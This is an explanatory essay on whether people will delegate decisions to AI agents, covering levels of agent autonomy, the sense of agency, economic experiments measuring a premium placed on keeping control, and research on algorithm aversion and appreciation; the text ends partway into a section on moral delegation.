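# Will people give up control to AI? Delegation, resistance and shared human-machine agency

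## What it means to give up control to an AI system

Giving up control to an AI system means letting it decide something its user would otherwise have decided, such as which flight to take or whether to spend the money. This became a practical issue with AI agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal the user has set. An agent can click through a website, fill in a form and pay, whereas a plain chatbot answers questions and leaves those steps to the user. People who use agents therefore have to choose how much to supervise, or they end up with a level of supervision they never chose. Psychologists, economists and engineers have studied how people respond, and they disagree about whether people will accept less control and on what terms.

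Giving up control to an AI system is usually called delegation, which means handing a decision or task to another person or a machine that then acts without asking at each step. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe a person giving an AI system an end goal and some constraints, and the system working out the means. Their example is a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action, and which has to avoid accidents faster than it could consult anyone. They also note a drawback, that people have less control or oversight when a system is more autonomous. How much control people lose depends on how one defines control.

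### Four kinds of control

Control includes at least four powers: setting the goal, choosing the means, approving or rejecting each action before it takes effect, and stopping the work partway. A person can hand over one of these and keep the rest.

Suppose a traveller wants a week in Lisbon in May for under $900. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only suggests flights. The traveller reads the list, picks one and buys the ticket herself, so she keeps all four powers. In Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter ran a similar search with Google's AI Mode, a conversational search tool. It returned a fare and a link in less than ten seconds and left the booking to the reporter.

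An agent that also carries out the steps of a task decides much of how it gets done. It decides how to weigh a long layover against a lower price, and then fills in the passenger form. In the same test, Google's Gemini agent spent 21 minutes finding a $767 flight to Cancún and asked before buying it. The traveller still approves the flight, but she may not see the ones the agent passed over, so she decides less than if she had chosen among ten options herself.

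Companies have started to build payment systems around a single approval from the customer. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes an agent from the company Booked AI that searched for, paid for and ticketed a real flight after the customer confirmed the flight and the fare. The payment would not have gone ahead if the details had differed from what the customer approved.

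A user can also give approval earlier, before the agent has found a specific purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by agents, has two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the final checkout and approves it. In the autonomous mode, the user approves a set of constraints, and the agent later assembles a purchase that fits them and signs for it with its own cryptographic key. The Lisbon traveller could be asleep when this happens. She has set the goal and limited the means, but she does not choose the particular flight. The standard recommends that her permission expire as soon as the task allows, which limits the time the agent has to act but does not by itself give her a way to interrupt it.

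The power to stop an AI agent is easy to overrate, because stopping it may not undo what it has already done. Afar's reporter imagines an agent that confuses two airport codes and buys a nonrefundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan, instead of Los Angeles. The traveller can switch the agent off the next morning, but she has still lost the fare. She gives up control of the goal only if the agent also decides where she should go or whether she should travel at all. Asking for "somewhere warm, you pick" gives up part of that control.

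### Levels of automation

Engineers have usually described such arrangements in terms of levels of automation. The idea goes back to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), in which the computer does more of the work at higher levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from that scale to a later model by Parasuraman and colleagues, which covers types of automation as well as levels, and then to the levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The SAE levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car does everything.

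*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's remaining role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and argues that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can still require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. The table sorts the paper's descriptions of the levels by kind of control.

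| User's role, in Feng and colleagues' levels | Who chooses the means | What the user approves | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user, with help on request | Any action the agent proposes | The user runs the work throughout |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent together | The plan, which the user can edit | Takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, after asking for preferences | The plan, through comments | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps with no direct takeover |
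| 4. Approver | The agent | Consequential actions, such as those the user listed beforehand | Rejects a proposed action |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Nothing | Emergency off-switch only |

The table has no column for who sets the goal because the answer is the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the user always sets the goal. This definition slightly overstates the user's control at the highest level. In their running example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The fully autonomous version of the agent writes its own research questions, and so decides much of what the request meant.

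Levels from different schemes are not equivalent either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scheme with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. In the earlier scheme, the AI is the "consultant", at level 2, and takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the user, at level 3, and the agent leads. Because the same word can describe nearly opposite arrangements, it is safer to state which power the user gave to the AI than to quote a level.

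### Holding control and feeling in control

So far, control has meant whether the agent would in fact halt if the traveller told it to, which is separate from people's impressions of whether it would. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) sorted more than 100 terms that psychologists had used for control and made a basic distinction between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control.

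The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling a particular action, such as pressing a key or turning a wheel, and its effects. Perceived agency is a person's broader belief that they can shape their life and surroundings. A person can have or lack this belief whether they book their own travel or leave it all to an agent.

People can have control of a car without acting as if they do. At SAE level 2, the car steers and manages its speed, and the driver does everything else, including watching the road. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, suggest that drivers who feel no agency over such a car may treat it as a level 3 car, which handles the whole driving task and prompts them to take over when necessary. They cite a study in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look ahead, but the drivers still failed to prevent a crash,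 even though they could have braked at any time.

People can also feel agency over events they did not cause. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who heard instructions for another person's movements just before the movements happened felt some agency over them. They also report that people feel strong agency when they reach a goal they intended, even if the movements along the way did not match their predictions. It is very uncertain whether this carries over from laboratory tasks to errands, but if it does, a traveller who ends up on the right flight might feel in control of a booking she barely touched.

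### How researchers measure acceptance

Firms that build these products have been unsure how much autonomy their customers want. Before booking agents could pay by themselves, a Priceline vice-president said in CNA Luxury's *What Is agentic AI* that the company did not yet have a view on this. Researchers have four ways of finding out.

The easiest way to find out whether people would give up control is to ask them. Case reports in *Travellers hand wallets to AI* that one in three international travellers would let an agent spend up to $1,000 without seeking approval for each purchase. The figure comes from a study that Mastercard ran with The Harris Poll among more than 15,000 consumers in 11 countries. Surveys can reach large and varied groups and can ask about products that hardly anyone has tried. But respondents risk nothing by answering and are probably imagining an agent that works,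 and Mastercard sells payment services for agents. Psychology has long relied on such answers. Haidt and Rodin observe that research on control has mostly studied the beliefs that people can consciously report.

Experiments with paid choices can put a price on control. Typically, a participant either makes a decision or delegates it to someone or something else, and her earnings depend on the result. Because the researcher sets the payoffs, the researcher can calculate what each choice was worth and see who kept a decision at a loss. Economists use the term "control premium" for the expected earnings a person gives up to make a decision herself. However, unless the experiment makes the odds clear, a participant who keeps the decision may simply doubt the other party's competence. The stakes are also small and participants have little experience with the agent, so the price may not hold for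 someone who has used the same agent for a year.

Usage records show what people do with real products, such as how often they interrupt an agent or whether they turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets it act without asking the user to confirm each action. The gap between usage records and survey answers can look enormous when the two measure different things. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that 70% of consumers are interested in using agents for travel planning, while traffic from large language models accounts for under 1% of room nights at Booking Holdings, a travel company. Being interested in planning with an agent is very different from booking through one, and a guest who arrives from a chatbot may well have made the booking by hand.

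Records also don't show people's reasons. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which a disengaged user approves whatever comes up, and a log would record that approval the same way as a careful one. Other people's rules also affect the figures. United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block outside AI agents from making reservations, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*. It added that an agent cannot make certain declarations for a traveller, such as the one about banned substances in baggage. If a United customer books by hand after that date, her booking doesn't show whether she prefers to keep control.

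*Sense of agency in joint action* (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024) divides measures of the sense of agency into explicit and implicit ones. In the explicit method, participants give a rating, for example of how much control they felt over an object on a screen, from 1 to 7. Ratings are easy to collect but easily distorted. Wen and colleagues point out that participants who notice several experimental conditions tend to give each a different score, even when the feeling is much the same in all of them.

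Intentional binding is the perceived shortening of time between a voluntary action and its effect. It is the best-known implicit measure of the sense of agency, which means that participants are not asked what they feel. In the original procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms), presses a key when she likes, and reports where the hand was when she pressed. In a separate block, she reports the time of a tone that she did not cause. These two reports serve as baselines. Then her key press produces a tone 250 ms later, and she reports the time of the press in one block and of the tone in another. If, to take invented numbers, she now places the press 15 ms later than in the baseline and the tone 45 ms earlier, the interval she perceives has shrunk from 250 ms to 190 ms, and the 60 ms difference is the binding. Researchers commonly take more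 binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

A simpler version of the measure uses no clock. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) played a tone 300, 600 or 900 ms after a key press and had participants mark the length of the gap on a scale from 0 to 1.2 seconds. Binding is the estimated gap minus the real one, so a negative number means the gap seemed shorter than it was. Both versions are noisy and need many trials, so they cannot show how a person felt about one particular action.

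Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency at all. *Methodological Factors Involved in the Study of Temporal Binding* recounts early experiments in which binding disappeared when magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement, which suggested that intention caused it. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* notes that later work points instead to the link between cause and effect, and *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites studies that found comparable binding where nobody intended the action. Seghezzi and colleagues, who call the measure "widely used, though debated", mention a 2019 meta-analysis that did find an effect of intention, alongside other influences such as predictability. People who perform better at a task generally report more control, but in Seghezzi and colleagues' own experiments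 binding fell as participants learned, though only under some kinds of feedback.

A difference in binding between two ways of working with a machine is therefore only modest evidence about how the work feels, and it is weaker still if one way is also more predictable. It is not evidence about whether people are willing to give up control, because someone may feel little agency over a flight booking and be glad of that.

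### Four views

Researchers and commentators who draw on these measures fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that people value control for its own sake and will give up something to keep it, even when a machine would serve them better. The second holds that people value control mostly as a means, and give it up once they expect better results without it. The third thinks control can be shared. Its members look to joint agency, the sense that "we" are doing something while each partner still feels their own part. Some of them look to we-agency, in which the individual feeling of control dissolves into that of the group, though Le Besnerais and colleagues doubt that this state exists. The fourth camp expects control to pass to machines without anyone deciding to give it up.

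## The view that people value control for its own sake

People who hold the first view accept that control is useful. Someone who books her own flight, for example, can avoid an airline she hates. But they claim she would want to choose the flight herself even if she could rely on somebody else to book an equally good one.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, trace this claim to several traditions. John Stuart Mill counted liberty among the elements of wellbeing. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan treat autonomy as a basic human need. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to their own plans, in which case an outcome may be worth more to someone who chose it than to someone who received it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, suggest that choosing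 may have come to feel good because it is usually useful. People usually know their own needs, so choosing tends to turn out well for them, and a person who gets a reward by her own action learns how to get it again. If so, the preference for choosing is a rule of thumb that works in most settings but costs people money in some.

The claim that people value control for its own sake is hard to test because people also have other ordinary reasons to keep a decision. They may doubt the other party's competence, distrust their motives, or dislike not knowing what they will do. To show that people value the decision itself, an economist has to remove or measure each of these reasons.

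### How economists isolate the value of deciding

Bartling and colleagues did this with a delegation game. In each game, a principal starts with the right to decide, and an agent may receive it. Whoever ends up with that right picks one of two versions of a project and an effort level, and pays for the effort. The effort level is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In one of the ten games, success earns the principal 220 points in the version she prefers and 190 in the version the agent prefers, while failure earns her 100 in both. A hundred points were worth 6 Swiss francs.

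The experimenters asked the principal for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the decision. The agent had already chosen his effort, which she couldn't see, and he received the decision only if that effort met her minimum. They instructed her to set the minimum at the point where she would just prefer delegating the decision to keeping it. Her answer therefore marks her point of indifference, whatever she believes about the agent, whereas her answer to a simple question about whether she wanted to delegate would have depended on how hard she expected him to work.

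Her choices also define two lotteries. She faces the control lottery if she keeps the decision. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. She then has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, or 136 on average. She faces the delegation lottery if the agent only just meets her minimum and picks the version he prefers. With a minimum of 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would choose exactly this effort and this minimum.

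In an invented example, she demands an effort of 60 from the agent as well. Her delegation lottery is then worth 154 points on average. She turns away agents who would earn her nearly 18 points more than she can expect to earn by herself.

That gap is suggestive, but comparing averages does not account for how the principal feels about risk or about the agent's earnings. So in the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues measured what each lottery was worth to the principal who had produced it. She saw the 20 lotteries from her ten games in random order, with no mention of principals, agents or delegation, and she was not told that they came from her own choices. For each lottery she named her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place. A computer then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her figure, she got the offer,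 and otherwise she played the lottery. Naming a false figure could only hurt her, since she might miss an offer she preferred to the lottery or get one she liked less.

At the point of indifference, keeping and delegating are worth the same to her, so:

*value of the control lottery + value of holding the decision = value of the delegation lottery*

The second part of the experiment measures the certainty equivalents of the two lotteries. The difference between them is the value of holding the decision. If deciding had no value of its own, the difference would be zero.

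On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. Averaged across the games, the difference was positive for 83% of them, and it appeared in all ten games. Principals who gave up more to keep control in one game tended to give up more in the others, though the correlation was moderate.

The 16.7% is a difference between sure payments, so it is not quite a control premium. In expected earnings, the delegation lotteries were worth 7.1% more, which is the fairer number to compare with most other experiments.

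Bartling and colleagues found that the premium principals placed on control was smaller when their interests conflicted more with the agent's. If the principals had been enjoying power over another person, the premium should have been largest in those cases. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making decisions that also suit the other party. The principals still paid for control when the agent wanted exactly what they wanted, which is discouraging for anyone who expects users to hand over decisions as soon as an assistant shares their aims.

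### The premium in other experiments

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) uses a simpler design. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated each person's chance of success. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. The difference in bets is about one decision in twelve, so the preference for control usually did not change what people chose.

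Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested whether 50 participants would let a computer algorithm make choices for them. In each round, participants tried to pick the better of two coloured shapes, either to win £10 or to avoid losing £10. There was no pattern to find, so guesses were right half the time and worth £5 on average in the winning rounds. After 120 practice rounds, participants could delegate each choice to the algorithm, whose success rate and fee were shown on the screen. In a winning round, for example, an algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £5 was worth £4 on average, so guessing was the better option. The researchers set the rates and fees so that delegating was better in half the rounds.

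Participants delegated in 29% of rounds. They chose for themselves in nearly half of the rounds where the algorithm was the better bet, but delegated in about 5% of the rounds where they were the better bet. In the winning rounds, an algorithm had to be worth £8.15 on average before participants were as likely to use it as not, a premium of £3.15. The premium in the losing rounds was £4.18. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two kinds of round, although people might have been expected to hand over a choice that could only lose them money, if only to avoid blaming themselves.

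They also argue that participants knew what they were doing. On average, participants accurately estimated how often they had delegated when they should have. This supports the claim only weakly, because people can know roughly how often they make mistakes without knowing when they make them, and the estimates were only loosely related to individual performance.

*Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) removed the other party. Korting was interested in contracts that let an electricity company switch off a household's air conditioner when the grid is under strain. Few households sign up; average participation was 9.4% in a consultancy's review of 32 such programmes.

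In her laboratory version, participants earned $1 for each word they found in a puzzle. They had 30 seconds and could pay for 60. Korting then offered them a gamble in which they would probably be able to buy the extra time cheaply but might not be able to buy it at all. She asked what fixed fee they would pay to avoid the gamble and be sure of the option. For someone who is neutral about both risk and control, the right fee is a weighted average:

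*fee = (1 − p) × low price + p × what the extra time is worth to her*

where *p* is the chance of losing the option. Say the low price is $1, the extra time is worth $3 to her and *p* is 10%. The fee should then be $1.20. If she offers $1.40, she is paying 20 cents, or about 17%, for something other than the time.

Korting's participants paid 9–32% too much on average by this standard, and 76% of them had a positive premium. Nobody else was making the decision, so distrust of another person or uncertainty about what that person would do can't explain the result. Her preferred estimates also account for people's tendency to overweight rare events. But the reasons participants gave suggest that they overestimated how useful the option would be, which is somewhat different from valuing control for its own sake and might fade with experience.

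The cleanest and most recent test is in *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026). For each participant, a program kept one lottery fixed and adjusted the top prize of another over ten choices until she had no clear preference between them. She then said what she would pay to pick between the two herself rather than let another participant pick for her. Because she likes both lotteries equally, it shouldn't matter to her who picks, so skill, trust and overconfidence can't explain why she would pay to choose.

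Across 1,422 people online, the average payment to choose was 5% of the lottery's value. About 54% would pay to choose, offering 14% of the lottery's value on average, while 27% would pay an average of 9% to have someone else choose. The other 19% would pay nothing either way. The median payment was 12 points on a lottery worth 1,350, or less than 1%. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the study with students in a laboratory, 46% would pay to choose, no longer a majority, and the median payment was zero.

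The payments had no clear relation to participants' answers on standard questionnaires about control and autonomy, including one that measures how much people like to be in control.

### The objection from overconfidence

People in the quiz and shape experiments may have kept decisions partly because they overestimated their own ability. In the shape experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that participants believed they had picked the right shape 57% of the time, when they had done so 50% of the time. Adjusting for each participant's estimate of their own accuracy lowers the premium they put on control from £3.15 to £2.50 in the winning rounds and from £4.18 to £3.53 in the losing ones. Overconfidence therefore explains roughly a sixth to a fifth of the premium.

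Overconfidence might explain a little more. Participants saw the two shapes before deciding whether to delegate, but estimated their overall accuracy only once, at the end. Someone who kept a choice because she had a strong hunch about that pair would therefore seem to be paying for control. This is less of a problem for the quiz, because Owens and colleagues used beliefs they had asked for separately. They also argue that the reverse mistake is possible. When people refuse to bet on others, researchers may take a desire for control to be overconfidence.

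The objection is weakest against the study by Bartling and colleagues, because its principals could buy whatever chance of success they wanted, so success did not depend on their skill. The principals might still have felt luckier when they controlled the project themselves. To check, the researchers offered to sell them the right to roll the dice that settled their payments. Ninety-one percent of the principals would not pay anything for it, and those who would pay did not place a larger premium on control. If principals kept the decision merely because they had started out with it, one would expect the premium to be larger among those more averse to losses, but it was not.

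I don't think any one of these experiments is enough to show that people value control for its own sake, but they have different weaknesses. Overconfidence can't explain the results of Freundt and colleagues' lotteries, and distrust can't explain the results of Korting's puzzles.

### Whether people resist the machine or the handing over

The delegates in these experiments range from a fellow participant to nobody at all.

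| Experiment | Who or what decides instead | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Another participant | 7.1% in expected earnings |
| Owens and colleagues | A partner | 8–15% of expected earnings |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | An algorithm | £2.50 on a £10 win, after allowing for overconfidence |
| Korting | Nobody; the option disappears | 9–32% above the practical value |
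| Freundt and colleagues | Another participant | 5% of the lottery's value |
| Freundt and colleagues | A coin toss | About 2.4% of the lottery's value |

People paid to keep control whether or not a machine was involved, so dislike of machines can't be the whole explanation. The table doesn't show whether people are more or less reluctant to give up control to a machine than to another person, because the tasks differ from row to row. Testing that requires comparing human and machine delegates with the same people or on the same task.

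For *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated to both less than they should have, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. The researchers conclude that apparent algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human judge over an algorithm that does as well or better, may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for oneself.

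In an earlier study, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) varied what people earned by ceding control to an algorithm and used a menu of such offers to find each person's price. If someone hands over control for a bonus of $2 but not for $1, her price lies in between. This price combines any dislike of algorithms with any dislike of handing over control, so the method could not separate the two. When participants had information about the algorithm's accuracy, they became more willing to rely on it, even where that cost more than trusting their own assessment, but they still underused it.

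Candrian and Scherer (2022) offer another explanation for the preference for AI delegates. They propose a social risk premium, meaning that people want compensation for a risk that comes with depending on another person but not with depending on a machine. The coin toss in the table fits this account. Freundt and colleagues ran it as a variant of their lottery study, and the average payment to keep the choice fell from 67 points to 33. Among the most consistent participants it fell to 15, which is not reliably different from zero. However, a coin is a poor stand-in for an AI agent because it has no skill and makes no judgement, and some participants may not have felt that they were giving anything up by tossing one.

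The two explanations are compatible. A person might want $5 for giving up a decision and another $5 for leaving it to somebody with a will of his own, but she would want only the first $5 if she left it to an AI system. People would then hand decisions to AI more readily than to another person, at least in hiring and forecasting tasks of this kind. They can still turn against algorithms that they have seen make mistakes, or object to machines making moral decisions. Gabi Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, reports that the way people trade control against benefits varies by context, and cautions against assuming a general aversion to algorithms.

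### What the premium costs as machines improve

Suppose someone expects to make $100 by deciding alone, and would give up 10% of what delegation pays to keep the decision. Delegation that pays *D* dollars is then worth only 0.9 × *D* to her. She delegates when 0.9 × *D* is more than 100, or when *D* is above about $111.

If the machine can make her $105, she decides for herself and earns $5 less than she could have. This loss grows as the machine improves, reaching about $11 just below the threshold, and then drops to zero because she delegates. When the machine can make $150, she still dislikes letting go and would give up $15 to avoid it, but the machine earns $50 more than she can, so she delegates. A premium of this kind only delays delegation, unless her own results improve as fast as the machine's.

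The delay depends on the person. Owens and colleagues' range of 8–15% puts the threshold between about $109 and $118. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants were far more reluctant to delegate. Scaled up to $100, their behaviour in the winning rounds implies a threshold of $163, or about $144 based on what they believed they could earn by themselves. By contrast, someone who would give up $9 to avoid the choice delegates to any machine that makes more than $91, even if it does worse than she would.

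All these thresholds are for a traveller who must either keep the whole decision or give it away. Unlike the participants with the shapes, who could not see the algorithm's pick before deciding, a traveller can usually read an agent's recommendation and then make up her own mind. If she approves it herself, she gets most of the benefit, keeps the power of approval, and loses mainly the time it takes to check.

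They also assume that the premium is a percentage, but it was measured with small stakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues paid participants the average of ten randomly chosen rounds, so reluctance to delegate cost each participant around 70 pence in total. People might behave quite differently if their pension were at stake.

The usual reply to the charge that the premium is a fixed few pennies is that it grows with the stakes. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled, from a little over one franc to a little over two. Korting found that it rose almost in proportion to the amount at stake. Freundt and colleagues still found a premium when they raised the stakes in their laboratory version, although at 43 points it was somewhat smaller than online, a difference that could be chance. These results do answer the charge, but even the doubled premium in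 Bartling and colleagues' experiment was a small sum.

For a decision worth $10,000, a person with a 10% control premium would delegate only once the machine could make her about $11,111. If the premium stopped growing at $10, she would delegate at $10,010. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth, because nobody in them had thousands of dollars at stake.

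## The view that people give up control when the results are better

People who hold the second view can accept that many people would pay something to decide for themselves, but they think this wish usually matters less than what a person gains by delegating. Someone who hires an accountant gives up most of the choices about her tax return, but she expects fewer mistakes and has her weekend free. The free time may even give her more control over the things she cares about. On this view, control is one good among others, and people trade it for accuracy, time or relief when they gain enough in return.

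The view also explains why some people refuse. A person who won't let an algorithm manage her savings may simply expect it to lose her money. If so, she should change her mind once she sees it do better than she would. But people sometimes turn down algorithms they have already seen do better, which is a problem for the view.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion*. Some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, and then all participants chose whether to tie their pay to its future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

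These participants passed up the better forecaster, the algorithm, but a wish for control doesn't explain their behaviour well. Someone who values control for its own sake has no particular reason to want more of it after watching an algorithm make an error. It seems more likely that participants cared about results and judged the algorithm too harshly.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore then found the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises their eight experiments, in which people were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about a picture (202 participants), forecasts of how popular songs would become (215) and forecasts of romantic attraction (286), where researchers had expected aversion. The effect weakened in an experiment where 403 people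 chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. A person gives up control when she takes an algorithm's advice over her own judgement, but not when she takes it over another adviser's. The first camp would therefore expect appreciation to weaken here, although overconfidence in one's own judgement could have the same effect.

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants in an investment game decided repeatedly whether to follow advice. At the start, similar shares followed a human adviser (56%) and an algorithm that gave no explanation (57.7%). By the seventh day of the game, the algorithm was ahead by 16.3 percentage points, but by the tenth its lead had shrunk to 65% against 58%, a gap that could be chance. The participants came from an online work platform and may have been more comfortable with technology than most people.

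### The right to adjust an algorithm

In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for ways to make people more willing to use an algorithm they know is imperfect. In three studies with paid forecasting tasks, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

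Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 1,000 coats next winter. If the manager has to choose between that forecast and her own, she may well choose her own. She is more likely to use the algorithm's forecast if she can adjust it by up to 20 coats, even though this gives her very little control over the final number.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) proposes that letting users adjust an algorithm's output satisfies a desire for personal control and may make them feel that the final decision is theirs. If that is right, people want control for its own sake, but are content with a little and will give up the rest. The manager may instead want to correct mistakes she expects the algorithm to make, but this fits the result less well because a change of 20 coats can't correct a large mistake.

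Either way, letting the manager adjust the algorithm's forecast does little harm. Even if her changes make it slightly worse, it will probably still be better than the one she would have made alone. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use forecasting algorithms, though those that did made fewer forecasting errors.

### What later research did to the picture

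After two decades of such experiments, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants. On average, consumers responded somewhat less favourably to AI than to the alternative, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.21. This measure is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of people respond to the alternative more favourably than the average person responds to AI, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

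*Not all AI is created equal* also reports that the effects are smaller in more realistic experiments. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI changes quickly, depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, another meta-analysis, by Qin, Zhou and colleagues, relates people's reactions to how capable they think the AI is and whether they think the decision calls for personal treatment.

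This supports the second view, because a small aversion that varies with the task and the AI's ability looks more like a judgement about results than a fixed dislike. But an average over so many kinds of experiment is weak evidence about control, since many of them may not have required anyone to give any up. Esade, Valenzuela's business school, published an article about the meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, which suggests that many people still hesitate when AI goes from helping to deciding.

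### How people weigh control against results

Someone might reject an algorithm because they dislike machines, doubt that it will perform well or don't want to lose the final say. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, varied these factors separately in three experiments. Their abstract reports 841 participants, but the three samples they describe add up to 631.

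In the first experiment, 211 people in the United Kingdom imagined investing 10% of their monthly income with either a human expert or an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each had a predicted return of 3% or 21%. Each would either recommend an investment and wait for the participant's permission, or make the investment and take the money from her account automatically. Each participant saw one of the 16 possible combinations and marked her preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

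The average answer moved 2.4 points towards the algorithm when it offered the higher return, but only 0.5 points when it left participants the final say. For the human expert, the shifts were 2.1 and 0.7 points. Participants showed no clear preference for humans or machines as such, since the average answer of 3.75 was not significantly different from the midpoint of 4.

People may answer differently when they have something to lose, so Schaap and colleagues repeated the experiment with real money. They gave 210 participants £1 to invest in what the researchers described as a one-minute trade. Participants who picked an agent that left them the final say then saw one button to buy and another to abort. The predicted return mattered about as much as before, but having the final say had no reliable effect on which agent people preferred.

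In the third experiment, another 210 people imagined a dating service in which an expert or an algorithm picked someone for them to meet, with an accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Having the final say now changed the average answer by 1.7 points for both the algorithm and the expert, while accuracy changed it by 1.3 points for the algorithm and 1.2 for the expert. Participants slightly preferred the human expert, but if they kept the final say with only one of the two, they generally preferred that one, even when it was the algorithm.

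The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each factor explains, with its effects for the algorithm and the expert added together.

| Experiment | Better results | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, imagined | 46% | 3% |
| Finance, with £1 | 46% | Under 1% |
| Dating, imagined | 18% | 28% |

Schaap and colleagues expect the public to adopt technology that reduces their control quite easily in many areas, though perhaps not in all.

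But the percentages depend heavily on the options the researchers chose. A 21% return is seven times as large as a 3% return. If the agents had offered 9% and 10%, the final say would probably have accounted for much more of the variation.

It is possible to estimate what the final say was worth without relying on these percentages. In the first experiment, 18 extra percentage points of return moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm, and the final say moved it 0.5 points. If the return had a steady effect across its whole range, then:

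*value of the final say = (0.5 ÷ 2.4) × 18 = about 4 percentage points of return*

The same calculation for the human expert gives nearly 6 points. That is a lot to give up when, as the paper notes, the stock market returns around 10% on average. For dating, the final say is worth 26 to 28 percentage points of accuracy, more than the whole gap between the better and the worse matchmaker. These figures are crude, because the calculation assumes a steady effect and nobody asked participants how much they would give up to keep the final say. Still, they suggest that control mattered to participants in the investment scenario, who would give it up because the gain on offer was very large.

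The experiment with real money is better evidence that people may not care about control over an investment at all. Participants responded to a difference of only 18 pence between the two predicted returns. But hardly anyone can tell whether a one-minute trade is a good idea, so being able to abort it was of little use. A veto over a date is more useful, because the person knows things about her own taste that no matchmaker does, and she would have to spend the evening with whoever the matchmaker picked.

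None of the participants could invest or find a date without an agent, either. The experiments therefore measure what people would give up to keep the power of approval. Most studies of the control premium instead try to measure what people would give up to make the whole decision.

### Giving up a decision for relief

People sometimes want to avoid a decision because it is unpleasant. Earlier experiments found that people hand moral decisions to other people partly to feel less responsible. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people would do the same with AI, in two studies with a total of 5,639 participants.

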